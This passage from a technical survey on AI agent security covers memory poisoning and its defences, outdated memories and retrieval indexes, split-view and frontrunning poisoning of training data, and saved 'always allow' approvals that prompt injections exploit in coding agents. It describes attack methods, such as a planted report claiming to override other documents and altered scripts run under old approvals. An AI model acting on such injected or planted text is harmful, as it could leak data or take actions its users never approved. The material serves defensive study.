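u is the expected future usefulness and r is the reliability of the information. Suppose the model rates a colleague's address as essential (u = 1) and the sender as completely unreliable (r = 0). U is then 0.6, and the program saves the address. The middle level can thus admit the very attack with which Torres and colleagues illustrate the problem. In their tests, it still let through between 70% and 84% of the planted claims with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The formula treats orders as dangerous and facts as safe, which is a sensible rule against prompt injection but a poor one against false facts.

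At the strictest level, a model checks whether an entry could redirect messages, leak information or permit an unauthorised action, and rejects it on that ground alone. A second model then checks for signs that the message has misled the first. These checks reduced the share of planted claims that entered memory to 15% on average with three of the models, but 77% still entered with the small Llama 3.1 8B. When Torres and colleagues added another check at retrieval, the share of attacks that changed the agent's behaviour fell below 12% on average for the three stronger models and to 20% for Llama.

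The defence reduced usefulness only slightly in the tests. For A-Mem, the memory system that Torres and colleagues discuss in most detail, a score for how closely answers matched the correct ones usually fell by 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. The test covered one simulated working week, so it may not include many of the awkward but legitimate messages found in a real inbox. Torres and colleagues also chose the weights in their formulas by intuition and tested only attackers who did not know about the defence. An attacker who knew about it could word a claim to score well. The strictest level needs up to two extra model queries for every candidate memory, and the check at retrieval needs more.

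A simpler measure is for agents to save less. OpenClaw likely did better in MPBench partly because its retention policy is more conservative, and Dash and colleagues recommend policies that state precisely what an agent may store. They acknowledge that such limits have a drawback, since saving and retrieving freely helps agents with long tasks.

### Keeping a record of where a memory came from

Dash and colleagues also propose two structural changes but test neither. Source isolation would stop an agent from giving outside text the same standing as the user's words when it decides what to save. Provenance tracking would store each entry's origin with it, so that the program could rank entries from untrusted sources lower or set them aside.

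Zang and colleagues tested a form of provenance by marking memories derived from tools as untrusted and having the agent give them less weight when planning. PipePoison's success rate fell from between 67% and 73% to between 51% and 56%. The agent retrieved the planted entries about as often as before, and in most cases it still followed them. A security warning in the system prompt did no better (53% to 61%). The most effective of the eight defences they tried, which finds and resolves contradictions between memories, reduced the rate to between 41% and 48%. The tests favoured this defence because the correct answer was already in memory to contradict the false one. It would find no contradiction if the false claim were about a new supplier on which the agent had nothing stored.

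These results count against labels that only advise the model, but not against labels that the program enforces. In Louck's design, for example, an untrusted memory cannot determine a payment without independent confirmation or the user's fresh approval. This rule holds even if the attacker's text completely convinces the model. However, it depends on labels surviving summarising, copying and skill writing, which tend to erase the record of where a memory came from. Louck's rule that notes derived from untrusted material stay untrusted helps, but an agent that reads email all day would soon have few trusted memories left.

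Enforcement also gives the user more work. When a colleague really changes address and announces it by email, the agent has to ask the user before using the new one. If the user is busy and the agent keeps the old address in the meantime, it will be relying on a memory that has become false since it was saved.

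## Memories and search indexes that have gone out of date

A colleague's address can be correct when an agent saves it and wrong a month later, even if nobody planted false information. The agent may have stored either a copy or a reference, and the two go out of date differently. A copy contains the information itself, such as "Anna works in the Leeds office", and becomes false if the facts change and nobody updates it. A reference, such as a web address, a file path or the name of a software package, leads to information kept somewhere else, which somebody can change without altering the reference.

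An attacker only needs to benefit from the old version to exploit an outdated copy. For example, a former supplier may still own the bank account the agent has on file, or a stranger may now have a phone number that an employee gave up. An attacker who exploits a reference must first gain control of whatever it points to, but can then choose what the agent receives.

Fetching information again keeps a stored copy current, but it also gives an attacker who has hijacked the reference a chance to harm the agent. A program can prevent this by recording a hash (a short fingerprint computed from the contents) and refusing anything that doesn't match, but then the agent also misses genuine corrections. For each stored item, a designer has to decide whether old or new information is more dangerous.

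### Addresses that lead somewhere new

In May 2022, an attacker took over ctx, a small Python package. The maintainer's account at the Python Package Index, the public site where programmers download such packages, used an email address at a domain that had expired. The attacker registered the domain on 14 May, reset the account's password by email, and uploaded a version of ctx that collected environment variables, where programs often keep passwords and access keys. The site removed it ten days later.

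The site still trusted an email address that now belonged to someone else, and programmers' project files still named a package that now contained the attacker's code. Because the installation command had not changed, an agent following a saved procedure to install ctx would also have fetched the malicious version.

The clearest case of the same flaw is in AI training data. Some large training sets consist only of a list of web addresses. A maintainer collects the pages, checks them and publishes the list, and each user then downloads the pages separately, perhaps years later. Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, point out that an attacker who can't modify the published list can still modify the content at its addresses. They call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the downloader see different content at the same address.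 An attacker can gain control of an address by buying its expired domain, as attackers already routinely do to exploit the trust a domain retains.

Split-view poisoning works like the symbolic-link attack on Unix, but the attacker has far more time, because most of these lists stay unchanged long after publication, even when a significant part of the content has gone stale. A maintainer could publish a hash beside each address so that downloaders can reject altered pages, but they would also discard pages with harmless edits, such as a corrected spelling mistake. A link in an agent's memory has the same weakness, and usually no maintainer checked the page in the first place.

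### Whether models notice an outdated memory

If newer information is also in memory, a model might work out that an older entry is no longer true. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 400 invented conversation histories. In each one, a user says something early on and later mentions a change that makes it out of date, without pointing this out. For example, a user says they cycle to work every day and later asks how to recover from a broken leg. The relevant conversations were placed among unrelated ones, up to 150,000 tokens in total.

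Each history came with three probes. State resolution asks directly whether the old fact still holds ("does the user still commute by cycling?"). Premise resistance takes the old fact for granted, for example by requesting a maintenance plan for the bike that the user rides every day. Implicit policy adaptation is an ordinary request whose answer depends on the new situation, such as a commute plan for this week. Half of the histories contain a direct change to the same fact, such as a new home, and half an indirect one, such as the broken leg. The scores below average the two halves:

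| System | State resolution | Premise resistance | Implicit policy adaptation | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5% | 22.0% | 63.0% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.0% | 3.8% | 31.0% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 2.0% | 23.0% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.8% | 0.0% | 6.3% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini with LightMem | 37.0% | 0.8% | 15.5% | 17.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMem | 90.0% | 76.5% | 37.5% | 68.0% |

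Even a model that recognises a fact as outdated when asked about it will often go along with a request that assumes the fact is still true. The premise resistance probe in STALE tests for this, and it is the probe closest to an attack. An attacker could begin an email with "since Anna still approves invoices" and would not need to persuade the agent that the old arrangement still holds. In STALE, however, the assumption came from the user, and an agent might be more suspicious of an outsider's email.

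None of these models is newer than March 2026, so later ones may do better. Some of the indirect cases are also debatable. In one, a user who lived in Portland later mentions finding a bark scorpion in a boot during dry, hot weather, and the model is supposed to conclude that the user has moved away. A sensible assistant might instead ask whether the user is on holiday.

LightMem and CUPMem are memory systems added to the same small model. LightMem's search returned the newer evidence for 77.5% of the questions on the first two probes, but on premise resistance the model still failed 99% of the time when it had that evidence. The problem began when new information arrived. LightMem found the matching old entry among its top three results in 60.5% of cases, but marked only 3.3% of those entries as needing an update. CUPMem, which Chao and colleagues built themselves, makes this decision explicitly.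 When a conversation brings new information, a model marks each older entry it might affect as still valid, outdated, replaced or unknown. Later answers rely only on entries that passed this check. This raised the overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%, although ordinary requests still failed more than half the time.

### Larger models and newer dates

In *The Memory Trust Gap*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) tested four sizes of the Qwen3 model, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). When the prompt contained only an outdated memory, models of every size acted on it in 92% to 100% of cases. This is little evidence about their judgement, because nothing in the prompt indicated that the memory was out of date.

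The second test is more informative. A calendar entry in the prompt gives the meeting as Room B, while a stored note says Room A. The smallest model followed a plain note 19% of the time, and the other three never did. Hu and Ramachandran then made the note look more credible in steps, partly by giving it a more recent date than the calendar entry:

| Model size (billions of parameters) | Followed the plain note | Followed the most credible-looking note |
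|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 19% | 63% |
| 1.7 | 0% | 72% |
| 4 | 0% | 93% |
| 8 | 0% | 100% |

The experiment varied four features of the note independently to separate their effects. A newer date raised the share of cases in which the 8-billion model followed the note by 56 percentage points, while an official-sounding source raised it by only 14. The date had an effect even when it was newer by a single day. The larger models read the dates correctly, which is probably why the dates misled them.

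Trusting the more recent of two records is usually sensible, and a person might have gone to Room A too. The lesson is more about where the date comes from. If the agent program dates each memory by when it was saved, an attacker can make an old claim look current by getting the agent to save it again. If the date comes from the text, the attacker can write any date.

Labelling each item with its source and time raised accuracy to 90% and 95% in the two larger models, but only to 79% and 72% in the two smaller ones. Removing the outdated item before the model saw it raised all four to at least 95%. A written rule to prefer the newest authoritative source had little effect and sometimes made things worse. All of these models are small by current standards. Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters behaved similarly, but the trend may not continue in models hundreds of times larger.

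In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of showing a model an outdated fact alongside the current one. They gave models four numbered statements and told them that a higher number replaces a lower one. When the statements were the latest fact and three unrelated ones, both models answered all 74 questions correctly. When one unrelated statement was swapped for the old version of the fact, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for Qwen3-14B. In all 50 errors, the models gave the old value.

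However, the facts were invented and often contradicted what the models had learned in training. One history first attributes *The Marriage of Figaro* to Pierre Beaumarchais, its real author, and later to Thomas Kyd. A model that answers "Beaumarchais" may be recalling the truth instead of trusting the older statement. Poikarayil and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest using unfamiliar names or reversing the order of the statements. The size of the drop is uncertain until someone tests one of these changes.

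### Revoked policies that come back in a search

In these tests the model had some clue to which item was current, such as a date or a number, but agents often have none. Shen and colleagues note that memory systems usually pass the model only an entry's text, without its date or status. They stored a revoked policy and its replacement in five memory systems, asked an ordinary question, and let the agent choose between a safe and an unsafe action. Two systems returned both policies and always ranked the revoked one first. One of the two, mem0, normally hides expired entries, but the researchers turned this off for the test. With those two systems, nine models took the unsafe action in 43.1% of 1,620 trials.

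An instruction to disregard superseded facts reduced this only to 37.2%, since the model couldn't identify them. A filter that removed revoked entries before they reached the model reduced it to zero. The filter relies on entries being marked as revoked, and the marks were often missing. When the policy change arrived as ordinary text instead of a marked record, Graphiti recorded the revocation in four of nine scenarios and mem0 in none.

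For entries without marks, Shen and colleagues built a guard that looks for pairs of conflicting memories and withholds the older one. An early version treated search results as if they were in chronological order. With a system that supplied no dates, it withheld the current policy and kept the revoked one, which raised the unsafe-action rate from 0% to 100%. If the final version can't determine which entry is older, it keeps both and reports the conflict.

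### Memories that depend on a withdrawn one

Even if the filter hides a revoked fact from the agent, conclusions the agent drew from it earlier remain in memory. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, give the example of an agent that notes that a hotel has rooms on 10 January, infers that the hotel is suitable, and decides to book it. When the agent learns that the hotel is sold out, it needs to revisit all three entries, though only the first directly contradicts the news.

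PACMI stores these dependencies as links between memories and works in three steps:

1. A model compares the new information with each stored memory and identifies the ones it directly replaces. PACMI marks these as superseded.
2. The program follows the links outward. A claim that a superseded memory supported becomes "needs verification", and a decision that used the claim becomes "historical only". If several paths reach the same memory, the program applies the stronger of the resulting marks.
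3. For questions about the present, the search ranks active memories higher and superseded ones lower. If a question assumes a superseded fact, the program adds both the old and the new fact to the prompt with a correction.

A memory about a different hotel stays active even if its wording is similar, because no link leads to it. PACMI also keeps the original text of every entry, so the agent can still answer questions about the past. A simpler method that rewrote memories in place got only 42% of such questions right. The basic idea goes back to the truth maintenance systems of the 1970s, which recorded the reasons for each conclusion and withdrew the conclusion when a reason no longer held.

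On a benchmark of 100 cases and 300 questions, PACMI made 3 errors, and the best competing method made 29. Without its check for outdated assumptions, PACMI made 50 errors on 100 questions about such assumptions alone. The cascade explains less than half of the gap between the two methods, since PACMI made only 11 errors without it. With so few errors, the increase from 3 to 11 could be chance (p = 0.0574, just above the usual threshold of 0.05). The cascade probably had little effect because each case had only six memories and the prompt had room for five items, so the model nearly always saw the new information anyway. An agent with thousands of memories might benefit more from the cascade, but Wang and colleagues didn't test one.

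They also supplied the links by hand. In a real agent, something has to record them, and a missing link leaves a bad conclusion in place. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026) proposes recording them when the agent reaches a verdict. Its example is a memory that a software library "passed verification". The entry was true when the agent wrote it, but a component the library depended on later failed. Agents that relied on such memories published 55% of the failing items one step away from the original failure, and 71% of those three or more steps away. The proposed system, Tether, adds to each verdict the exact versions it relied on, so a program can later find every verdict that depended on a bad version.

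Cleaning up after memory poisoning requires the same record of what was derived from what as withdrawing an honest mistake. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents derived new skills from old ones over several rounds. Removing the harmful original skills recovered little of the lost performance, while removing everything derived from them recovered more, though not all of it.

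### Deleted documents that an index still returns

A retrieval index is made of copies, so it goes out of date just as memories do. Ding and colleagues cite a study in which ordinary retrieval returned outdated facts 15% to 40% of the time when the underlying facts kept changing.

RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *ConfusedPilot*, measured the delay in a commercial product, Copilot for Microsoft 365, which answers employees' questions from company documents. In their scenario, a saleswoman writes a false sales report, waits for Copilot to index it and then deletes it. An executive who asks about sales shortly afterwards gets the false figures, with a link that leads nowhere. The window was short:

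| What someone removed | Time for which Copilot's text answers still used it |
|---|---|
| A false document | 42 seconds |
| False text within a document | 74 seconds |
| A genuine document | 164 seconds |
| Genuine text within a document | 183 seconds |

An attacker would need luck or inside knowledge to have the executive ask within 42 seconds. The damage can last longer if someone pastes Copilot's answer into a new document, because Copilot then indexes that document too and deleting the original no longer helps. A new false report designed to displace the genuine ones also took time to change the answers, between 74 seconds and nearly seven minutes depending on how many documents dealt with the subject. A correction would presumably face a similar delay.

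RoyChowdhury and colleagues attribute the stale answers to periodic indexing, which they consider acceptable for public material or non-binding advice. Their figures are for one product in 2024, and other indexes may be updated only nightly or weekly.

Outdated code is more directly harmful because a program may run it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports a test on 17 examples in which researchers changed how a Python function must be called and gave models only the old code. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B wrote code incompatible with the new version in 15 cases and GPT-4.1-mini in 13. Adding the current code lowered the rate of incompatible code by 47 to 65 percentage points, even with the old code still present. The book also describes a race condition that remains when a program checks files only at the start of indexing, because a file can change while the program is building the index.

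### Sources that change after review

An attacker can also put false text into the documents that an index copies. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a model answers from retrieved passages. PoisonedRAG, a 2024 attack, adds passages that an LLM has written to produce a chosen answer to a particular question. RoyChowdhury and colleagues used a cruder method that works for any question on a subject. They wrote in the false report that it overrides all other documents. Without that claim, Copilot presented the false report and the genuine one together, and a reader could see that they disagreed.

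These texts are false from the start, so by themselves they belong with planted memories. They become a time-of-check problem if the attacker adds them to a source that someone has already approved. Suppose a company reviews a supplier's online manual, finds it accurate, and adds it to the sites it indexes every night. Whoever controls the manual can rewrite it the next day, and the index will automatically import the new text. The nightly update makes the attack faster, whereas a company that never updated its index would still have the text it reviewed. The company could hold changed pages for a second review, but if the site changes often, someone would have to read many harmless edits.

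### Access rights copied into the index

An index's copied permissions can outlast a user's real access, as with Azure AI Search. *ConfusedPilot* raises a related danger in which an owner shares a confidential file by mistake and withdraws access before anybody opens it, but Copilot may already have indexed it. The study measured windows of 164 and 183 seconds for deleted documents and deleted text, but it gives no separate figure for withdrawn access, so these measurements don't quite establish the danger.

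*Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (2026) describes three ways to enforce permissions in an index. The most common attaches access rights to each passage and filters the results. Another builds a separate index for each group of users. A newer method transforms the embeddings so that a query matches only passages stored under the same policy. A filter makes it easy to withdraw one person's access, if the stored rights are current. This is presumably harder when the policy is built into the embeddings, because they may need recomputing.

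Filters can fail because of bugs as well as out-of-date data. *Beyond Similarity Search* (2026) simulated bugs in filters written as part of an application, and 0.2% of 1,000 queries returned another customer's data. No queries did when the database itself enforced access row by row. Keeping documents and embeddings in one database also let both be updated atomically, which removed a gap between the two updates that averaged 3.54 milliseconds. That improvement is small if withdrawn permissions reach the database only in the next nightly import.

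Filters are less dependable when they infer a user's permissions from the wording of a question or the user's apparent role. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of such protections, cites a confidentiality filter that caught only 74.35% of what it should have when questions didn't name the project. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* suggests testing a shared index of source code by having people with different permissions ask the same question. If they get identical answers, the index lets people bypass their permissions.

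It is better to use the copied permissions only to narrow the search, and then check with the source system about the few passages that are about to enter the prompt. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes such checks, made just before the retrieved text reaches the model. Ten passages need at most ten checks, which is practical even if checking a million is not. The source system's answers must be recent enough, a problem that Google's Zanzibar addresses with tokens. The check also doesn't cover text that the agent has already summarised in its long-term memory. A user who has lost access to a document may still learn its contents from the agent's notes, unless the notes have inherited the document's permissions.

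### How often to check again

Research on web crawlers, the programs that copy pages for search engines, offers a way to estimate how stale a collection of copies will be. Junghoo Cho and Hector Garcia-Molina modelled pages as changing at random, at an average rate λ. If a program last checked a page t days ago, the chance that its copy is still current is e^(−λt). Averaging this over a recheck interval of T days gives the average freshness:

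(1/T) ∫₀ᵀ e^(−λt) dt = (1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT).

For a fact that changes every 60 days on average, the daily rate of change λ is 1/60. If the agent rechecks it every 30 days (T = 30), λT is 0.5 and the freshness is (1 − e^(−0.5)) / 0.5, or about 0.79, so the agent gets an outdated value in about 21% of reads. Weekly checks reduce this to 5.6% and daily checks to 0.8%. When checks are frequent compared with changes, the stale share is roughly λT/2, so halving the interval roughly halves the stale share.

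The formula assumes that changes happen independently of the checks and that reads are spread evenly over time. An attacker can break both assumptions. Suppose a company reviews a web page every 30 days and lets its agent follow the live page in between. If the attacker alters the page an hour after a review, the approval is wrong for 719 of the 720 hours between reviews. The page's average rate of change may still be low, because the attacker needs only one change. The attacker can also influence when the agent reads the page, for example by sending an email that leads the agent to consult it.

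If the agent uses a stored copy instead, the attacker makes the change just before the copy is taken. Carlini and colleagues call this frontrunning and describe how it would work on Wikipedia, whose official snapshots copy articles in a predictable and documented order. An attacker can work out when an article will be copied and edit it shortly beforehand. The false text stays in the snapshot even if editors remove it from the live article within minutes.

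Taking snapshots at unpredictable times makes frontrunning much harder. If editors remove a false edit after ten minutes, and the snapshot happens at a random moment in a 30-day month, the edit has about a 1 in 4,300 chance of being included. Random timing is less useful for the page that the company reviews, because the website's owner can see each visit in the server logs and change the page as soon as the reviewer leaves.

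## Approvals that outlast the situation they were given for

A user who approves a command judges it in one situation. Zhang and colleagues call a permission that remains usable after that situation ends "residual authority." An attacker can exploit such a permission without stealing or altering it, by creating a new situation in which it allows something the user would have refused.

### From a click to a stored rule

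When a user chooses "always allow", the program has to turn that choice into a rule it can compare with later actions. Suppose the user approves running a script with `python3 runner.py`. Codex saves the opening words of the command, here `python3 runner.py`. Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, saves only the first word, so its rule covers every later command that starts with `python3`. Goose, an open-source agent, saves only the name of the tool that ran the command, which is `shell`. Since the shell can run any command, approving one harmless script this way lets Goose run any shell command without asking.

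Zhang and colleagues worked out the approval rules of eight coding agents from their source code. They started at the code that controls whether each agent prompts the user and traced back to the click that had created the rule. To check their findings, they saved an approval in the usual way, then changed one feature of the command at a time to see which changes triggered a new prompt.

| Agent | What it stores | What a later action must match | How far an approval reaches |
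|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | A rule that allows | The tool's name | Later sessions |
| Gemini CLI | A rule that allows | The first word of the command | Later sessions |
| Codex | A rule that allows | The opening words of the command | Later sessions, in any project |
| OpenCode | A rule that allows | The whole command | Later sessions in the same project |
| OpenHands | A temporary approval | — | The same conversation |
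| Cline | A setting | The kind of action | Saves no approvals as rules |
| Continue | A setting | The tool | Saves no approvals as rules |
| Aider | A rule that refuses | The question it asked the user | Saves no approvals as rules |

None of the four rules that allow actions includes the task, the user's reason for agreeing, the contents of any file the command uses, or the environment it runs in, such as which program `python3` resolves to. Only OpenCode ties its rule to a project. A developer who reads `runner.py` in a familiar project and then approves it has agreed to something specific, but even the narrowest of these rules keeps only the command's wording and the project.

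In Codex, a saved approval can also remove a second layer of protection, the sandbox that normally limits which files commands can change. In Zhang and colleagues' test, the sandbox blocked a write outside the project folder, but the mode that Codex selected after matching a saved rule allowed the same write. They tested the saved rule and the write separately, so they did not demonstrate a complete attack.

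### How fast exposure grows

Let M(G, a) be the program's decision about action a when the user has accumulated the grants G. The program either allows the action silently or asks. Zhang and colleagues define exposure after h ordinary tasks as

P[M(G_h, a) = allow | M(G₀, a) ≠ allow],

where G₀ is the empty set of grants that a new user starts with. Exposure is thus the share of actions that would have required an approval at the start and now run without one. They built up grants from as many as 64 tasks in Terminal-Bench, a collection of jobs for agents that work at a command line, and measured exposure on actions they had kept apart from those tasks.

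Goose's exposure reached 1.00 after a single task. Gemini CLI's was 0.12 after one task, 0.44 after two and 0.84 after 64. After 64 tasks, Codex had reached only 0.12 and OpenCode 0.11. The last two are surprisingly close, since Codex accepts any command with the right beginning and OpenCode requires the whole command to match. Zhang and colleagues explain that exposure depends on how far a user's future work overlaps with past work, as well as on the breadth of the rule.

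These figures measure convenience as well as danger. People save approvals to stop the program from prompting them, and most of the actions behind Gemini CLI's 0.84 would have been harmless. The figures apply only to users who save approvals, because a user who allows each command just once accumulates no grants.

### What old approvals add to a prompt injection

To find out how much harm this exposure can do, Zhang and colleagues ran 508 cases in AgentDojo's simulated accounts. In each case, an agent encounters a prompt injection during an ordinary task. The program always permits the actions that the current task needs. It blocks any other action that changes something unless a grant from an earlier task allows it. Each grant covers a whole tool, as in Goose.

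The researchers chose the earlier tasks without checking whether they would produce a grant the attack could use. Any matching grant therefore arose by chance from ordinary use, which makes the results more convincing than if the researchers had deliberately collected the right grants.

An attack has to pass three stages, so its success rate is a product:

P(success) = P(attempt) × P(runs silently | attempt) × P(success | runs silently).

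For GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, the rates changed as follows:

| Earlier tasks | Model attempts the harmful action | Action runs silently, if attempted | Attack succeeds, if the action runs | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.8% | 0% | — | 0% |
| 1 | 39.3% | 17.3% | 78.0% | 5.3% |
| 8 | 39.9% | 67.0% | 65.5% | 17.5% |
| 64 | 40.8% | 99.5% | 68.7% | 27.9% |

In the last row, 0.408 × 0.995 × 0.687 ≈ 0.279. The model was almost as likely to attempt the harmful action at the start as at the end, since the program does not show it the list of grants. Nearly all of the increase comes from the middle stage, where actions the program once withheld now run without a prompt. The 95% confidence interval for the increase is 23.6 to 32.0 percentage points.

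After 64 tasks, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the highest success rate, 35.1%, although its attempt rate had fallen from 90.3% to 47.6%. Zhang and colleagues don't attribute the fall to the grants' effect on the model. When the program withholds an action, the model receives a message that can change what it does for the rest of the task.

No attack on Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded at any history length. The model attempted a harmful action in only one of the 508 cases at each length. With 16 or more earlier tasks, the program let that action run silently, but the attack still failed. Llama 3.3 70B also rarely attempted anything harmful, and the attack success rate against it never exceeded 0.4%. Old approvals can let a harmful action run only if the model attempts it, so a model that resists prompt injection protects its user even when the stored rules are far too broad. This protection may be weaker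 than these results suggest, because all 508 cases used the same template for the injected text and varied only the attacker's goal. An attacker who tailored the wording to one model might get it to attempt harmful actions more often.

Narrower grants reduced the success rate sharply. With 64 earlier tasks and the same attacks, Zhang and colleagues compared grants for a whole tool, grants for a wider group such as all email addresses at one company, and grants for one exact resource, such as a particular account or recipient:

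| Model | Whole tool | Wider group | Exact resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 35.1% | 11.6% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 27.9% | 8.8% | 2.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 23.7% | 9.6% | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 11.4% | 1.6% | 1.2% |

Some attacks still worked even with exact grants, because these grants record what the user allowed but not why. For example, a user might let an agent post a meeting reminder in a company's general Slack channel. If the program saves a grant for posting in that channel, an injected instruction can later make the agent post something embarrassing there under the same grant.

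### The same command in changed surroundings

An attacker can also change what an approved command does without changing the command itself. Zhang and colleagues tested this on Codex, Gemini CLI and Goose with their real approval systems. They built 55 cases from 90 Terminal-Bench tasks. In each case, the agent's command stays the same, but something it depends on changes. The command still does its original job but also creates a harmless marker file.

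In one case, the agent, Goose, had to run a benchmark script. The researchers let Goose run the original script and saved the approval, then altered the script. Without the saved approval, Goose asked for permission again, the test program refused on the user's behalf, and the marker file did not appear. With the saved approval, Goose ran the altered script without asking. All five repetitions gave the same result.

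Over the 55 cases, saved approvals raised the attack success rate by 24.9 percentage points on average across the three agents. The increase depended on what changed:

| What changed | What stayed the same | Cases | Increase from saved approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program that a command runs | The command's arguments | 21 | Up to 46 points |
| A library that a script imports | The script and the library's name | 20 | Up to 46 points |
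| The project's configuration | The command and the project | 10 | Only with Goose |
| The contents of a script | The script's path and the command | 2 | 30 points for Codex, 60 for Gemini CLI, 90 for Goose |
| The project or folder that a relative path leads to | The path as written and the command | 2 | None |

The largest increases come from two cases, each run five times, so Goose's 90-point increase corresponds to nine runs in ten. The ordering of the agents is better supported, because it matches how broad their rules are. Saved approvals helped the attacker with four kinds of change in Goose and three in Gemini CLI, but the gains in Codex were limited.

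The researchers chose earlier tasks that would leave a suitable grant in place. The 24.9-point increase is therefore an estimate for users who have already approved the relevant kind of command. It would probably be smaller for a user with an arbitrary history.

### Two advisories with a different cause

Zhang and colleagues introduce residual authority with several real incidents. They cite public security advisories for two of them, but neither advisory describes a stale approval.

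Mill and Vanunu (2025), who found CVE-2025-61260 at the security company Check Point, explain in *CVE-2025-61260* that a project could direct Codex to a settings file in the project's own folder. If that file listed MCP servers, Codex ran the commands for starting them as soon as a developer opened Codex in the project, without asking for approval then or earlier. NVD's *CVE-2025-61260 Detail* (2026) also says that Codex loaded the files "without requiring user confirmation". The flaw has been presented as a case in which Codex kept authorization from earlier interactions, but it belongs with flaws involving content that nobody checked, because a malicious project would have succeeded the first time anyone ran Codex in it.

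Mill and Vanunu describe a variant that is closer to a stale approval. An attacker could get a harmless entry accepted into a shared project and replace it later, because Codex trusted the file's location whatever the file contained. The developers' review would then be out of date, but Codex had no record of any review and would have run the commands without one. On 20 August 2025, OpenAI released version 0.23.0, which stops project files from redirecting Codex in this way. Mill and Vanunu confirmed that the fix works, although NVD lists 0.23.0 among the affected versions.

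OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026) describes two faults in Gemini CLI, with a combined severity score of 10.0 out of 10, that version 0.39.1 fixes. The first occurred when the program ran without a user present, such as in automatic checks of code that strangers submit. It trusted its working folder and loaded settings from it, though nobody had approved the folder. The second occurred in a mode that skips all prompts. The program ignored the details of the user's list of permitted commands, so an entry for the harmless command `echo` allowed any command. That entry would have failed in the same way when it was new, so the second fault did not depend on the approval's age.

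The evidence that coding agents reuse approvals in new situations comes from Zhang and colleagues' tests and a few of the vendor advisories that Santos-Grueiro collected. The two advisories show that programs often trust a project's files without asking for approval, which is arguably worse.

### What another prompt is worth

In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, an approval prompt always stops the attack, because the test refuses or withholds the action whenever the program asks. Real users might well approve the action. In the benchmark case, Goose would show them a routine request for the same task as before, with no sign that the script had changed.

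Approval figures from Claude Code suggest that users seldom refuse permission prompts. InfoQ (2026) reports Anthropic's earlier estimate that users accepted roughly 93% of prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* puts the figure at 97%. A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, since most of the commands are probably safe, as Anthropic acknowledges. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue as when people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Detecting it requires knowing how people respond to commands they should refuse.

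Anthropic tested how often people stop dangerous commands when prompted, according to the website Hyrax. Testers stopped 143 of 1,053 such commands, or 13.6%. They caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% once they had answered 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic was arguing for using that classifier by default, so an independent replication would be valuable.

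These numbers change how the AgentDojo result looks. If a user approves a share q of the harmful requests, GPT-4.1's attack success rate with no saved grants is roughly

0.368 × q × 0.687,

taking the last factor from the 64-task row. The experiment in effect sets q to zero. With q = 0.864, as in Anthropic's test, the result is about 22%, compared with 27.9% when saved grants cover almost everything. This is a crude estimate because it combines rates from different tasks. Still, it suggests that saved approvals cost a careful user far more protection than they cost a user who has stopped reading.

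Other studies also find that many users have stopped reading permission prompts. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a study of prompts for MCP tools, found that only 3 of 16 participants said they read them carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" to get rid of them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information to judge the action (some reports involved both). For example, a prompt for `python3 setup.py` looks routine whatever the script does.

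*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found a similar decline in reviews of code written by agents. Across 11,429 reviews by 400 repeat reviewers, the approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points from the reviewers' least experienced stage to their most experienced. They also left 22% less detailed comment. In the same projects, approval of code written by people fell, so the trend doesn't reflect a general drop in standards.

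Some saved approvals reflect neither trust nor neglect. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, attributes repeated approval partly to habit and the pressure to deliver. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. Some may have replaced a check before each action with general supervision, which could suit long tasks better.

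Standing approvals are useful because they save the user's attention for unusual requests, but a sandbox can also reduce the number of prompts. It lets commands run freely within fixed limits, and Anthropic reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in internal use. The program can skip a prompt because the sandboxed command can do little harm, so the decision doesn't depend on an old approval still being valid.

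### Approving the task instead of the command

People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users accept 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. Two systems make use of this by deriving permissions from the user's task, so approvals from earlier tasks have no effect.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write a list of permitted tool calls for each task, including limits on their arguments. Progent enforces the list and blocks all other calls. As the agent learns more, the model can propose changes to the list. A solver, a program that settles questions of logic exactly, checks whether the new list would allow any call that the old one did not. If so, somebody has to approve the change; otherwise it takes effect automatically.

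Suppose a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first the agent may only search for that email. The list turns out to require reading recent messages and posting a summary on Slack, so Progent needs approval to add those tools. Once the agent knows the user's Slack name, Progent narrows the rule for posting to that one recipient without approval. If one of the messages contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, the agent would need permission to send email. Adding that permission would again require approval, which the user can refuse.

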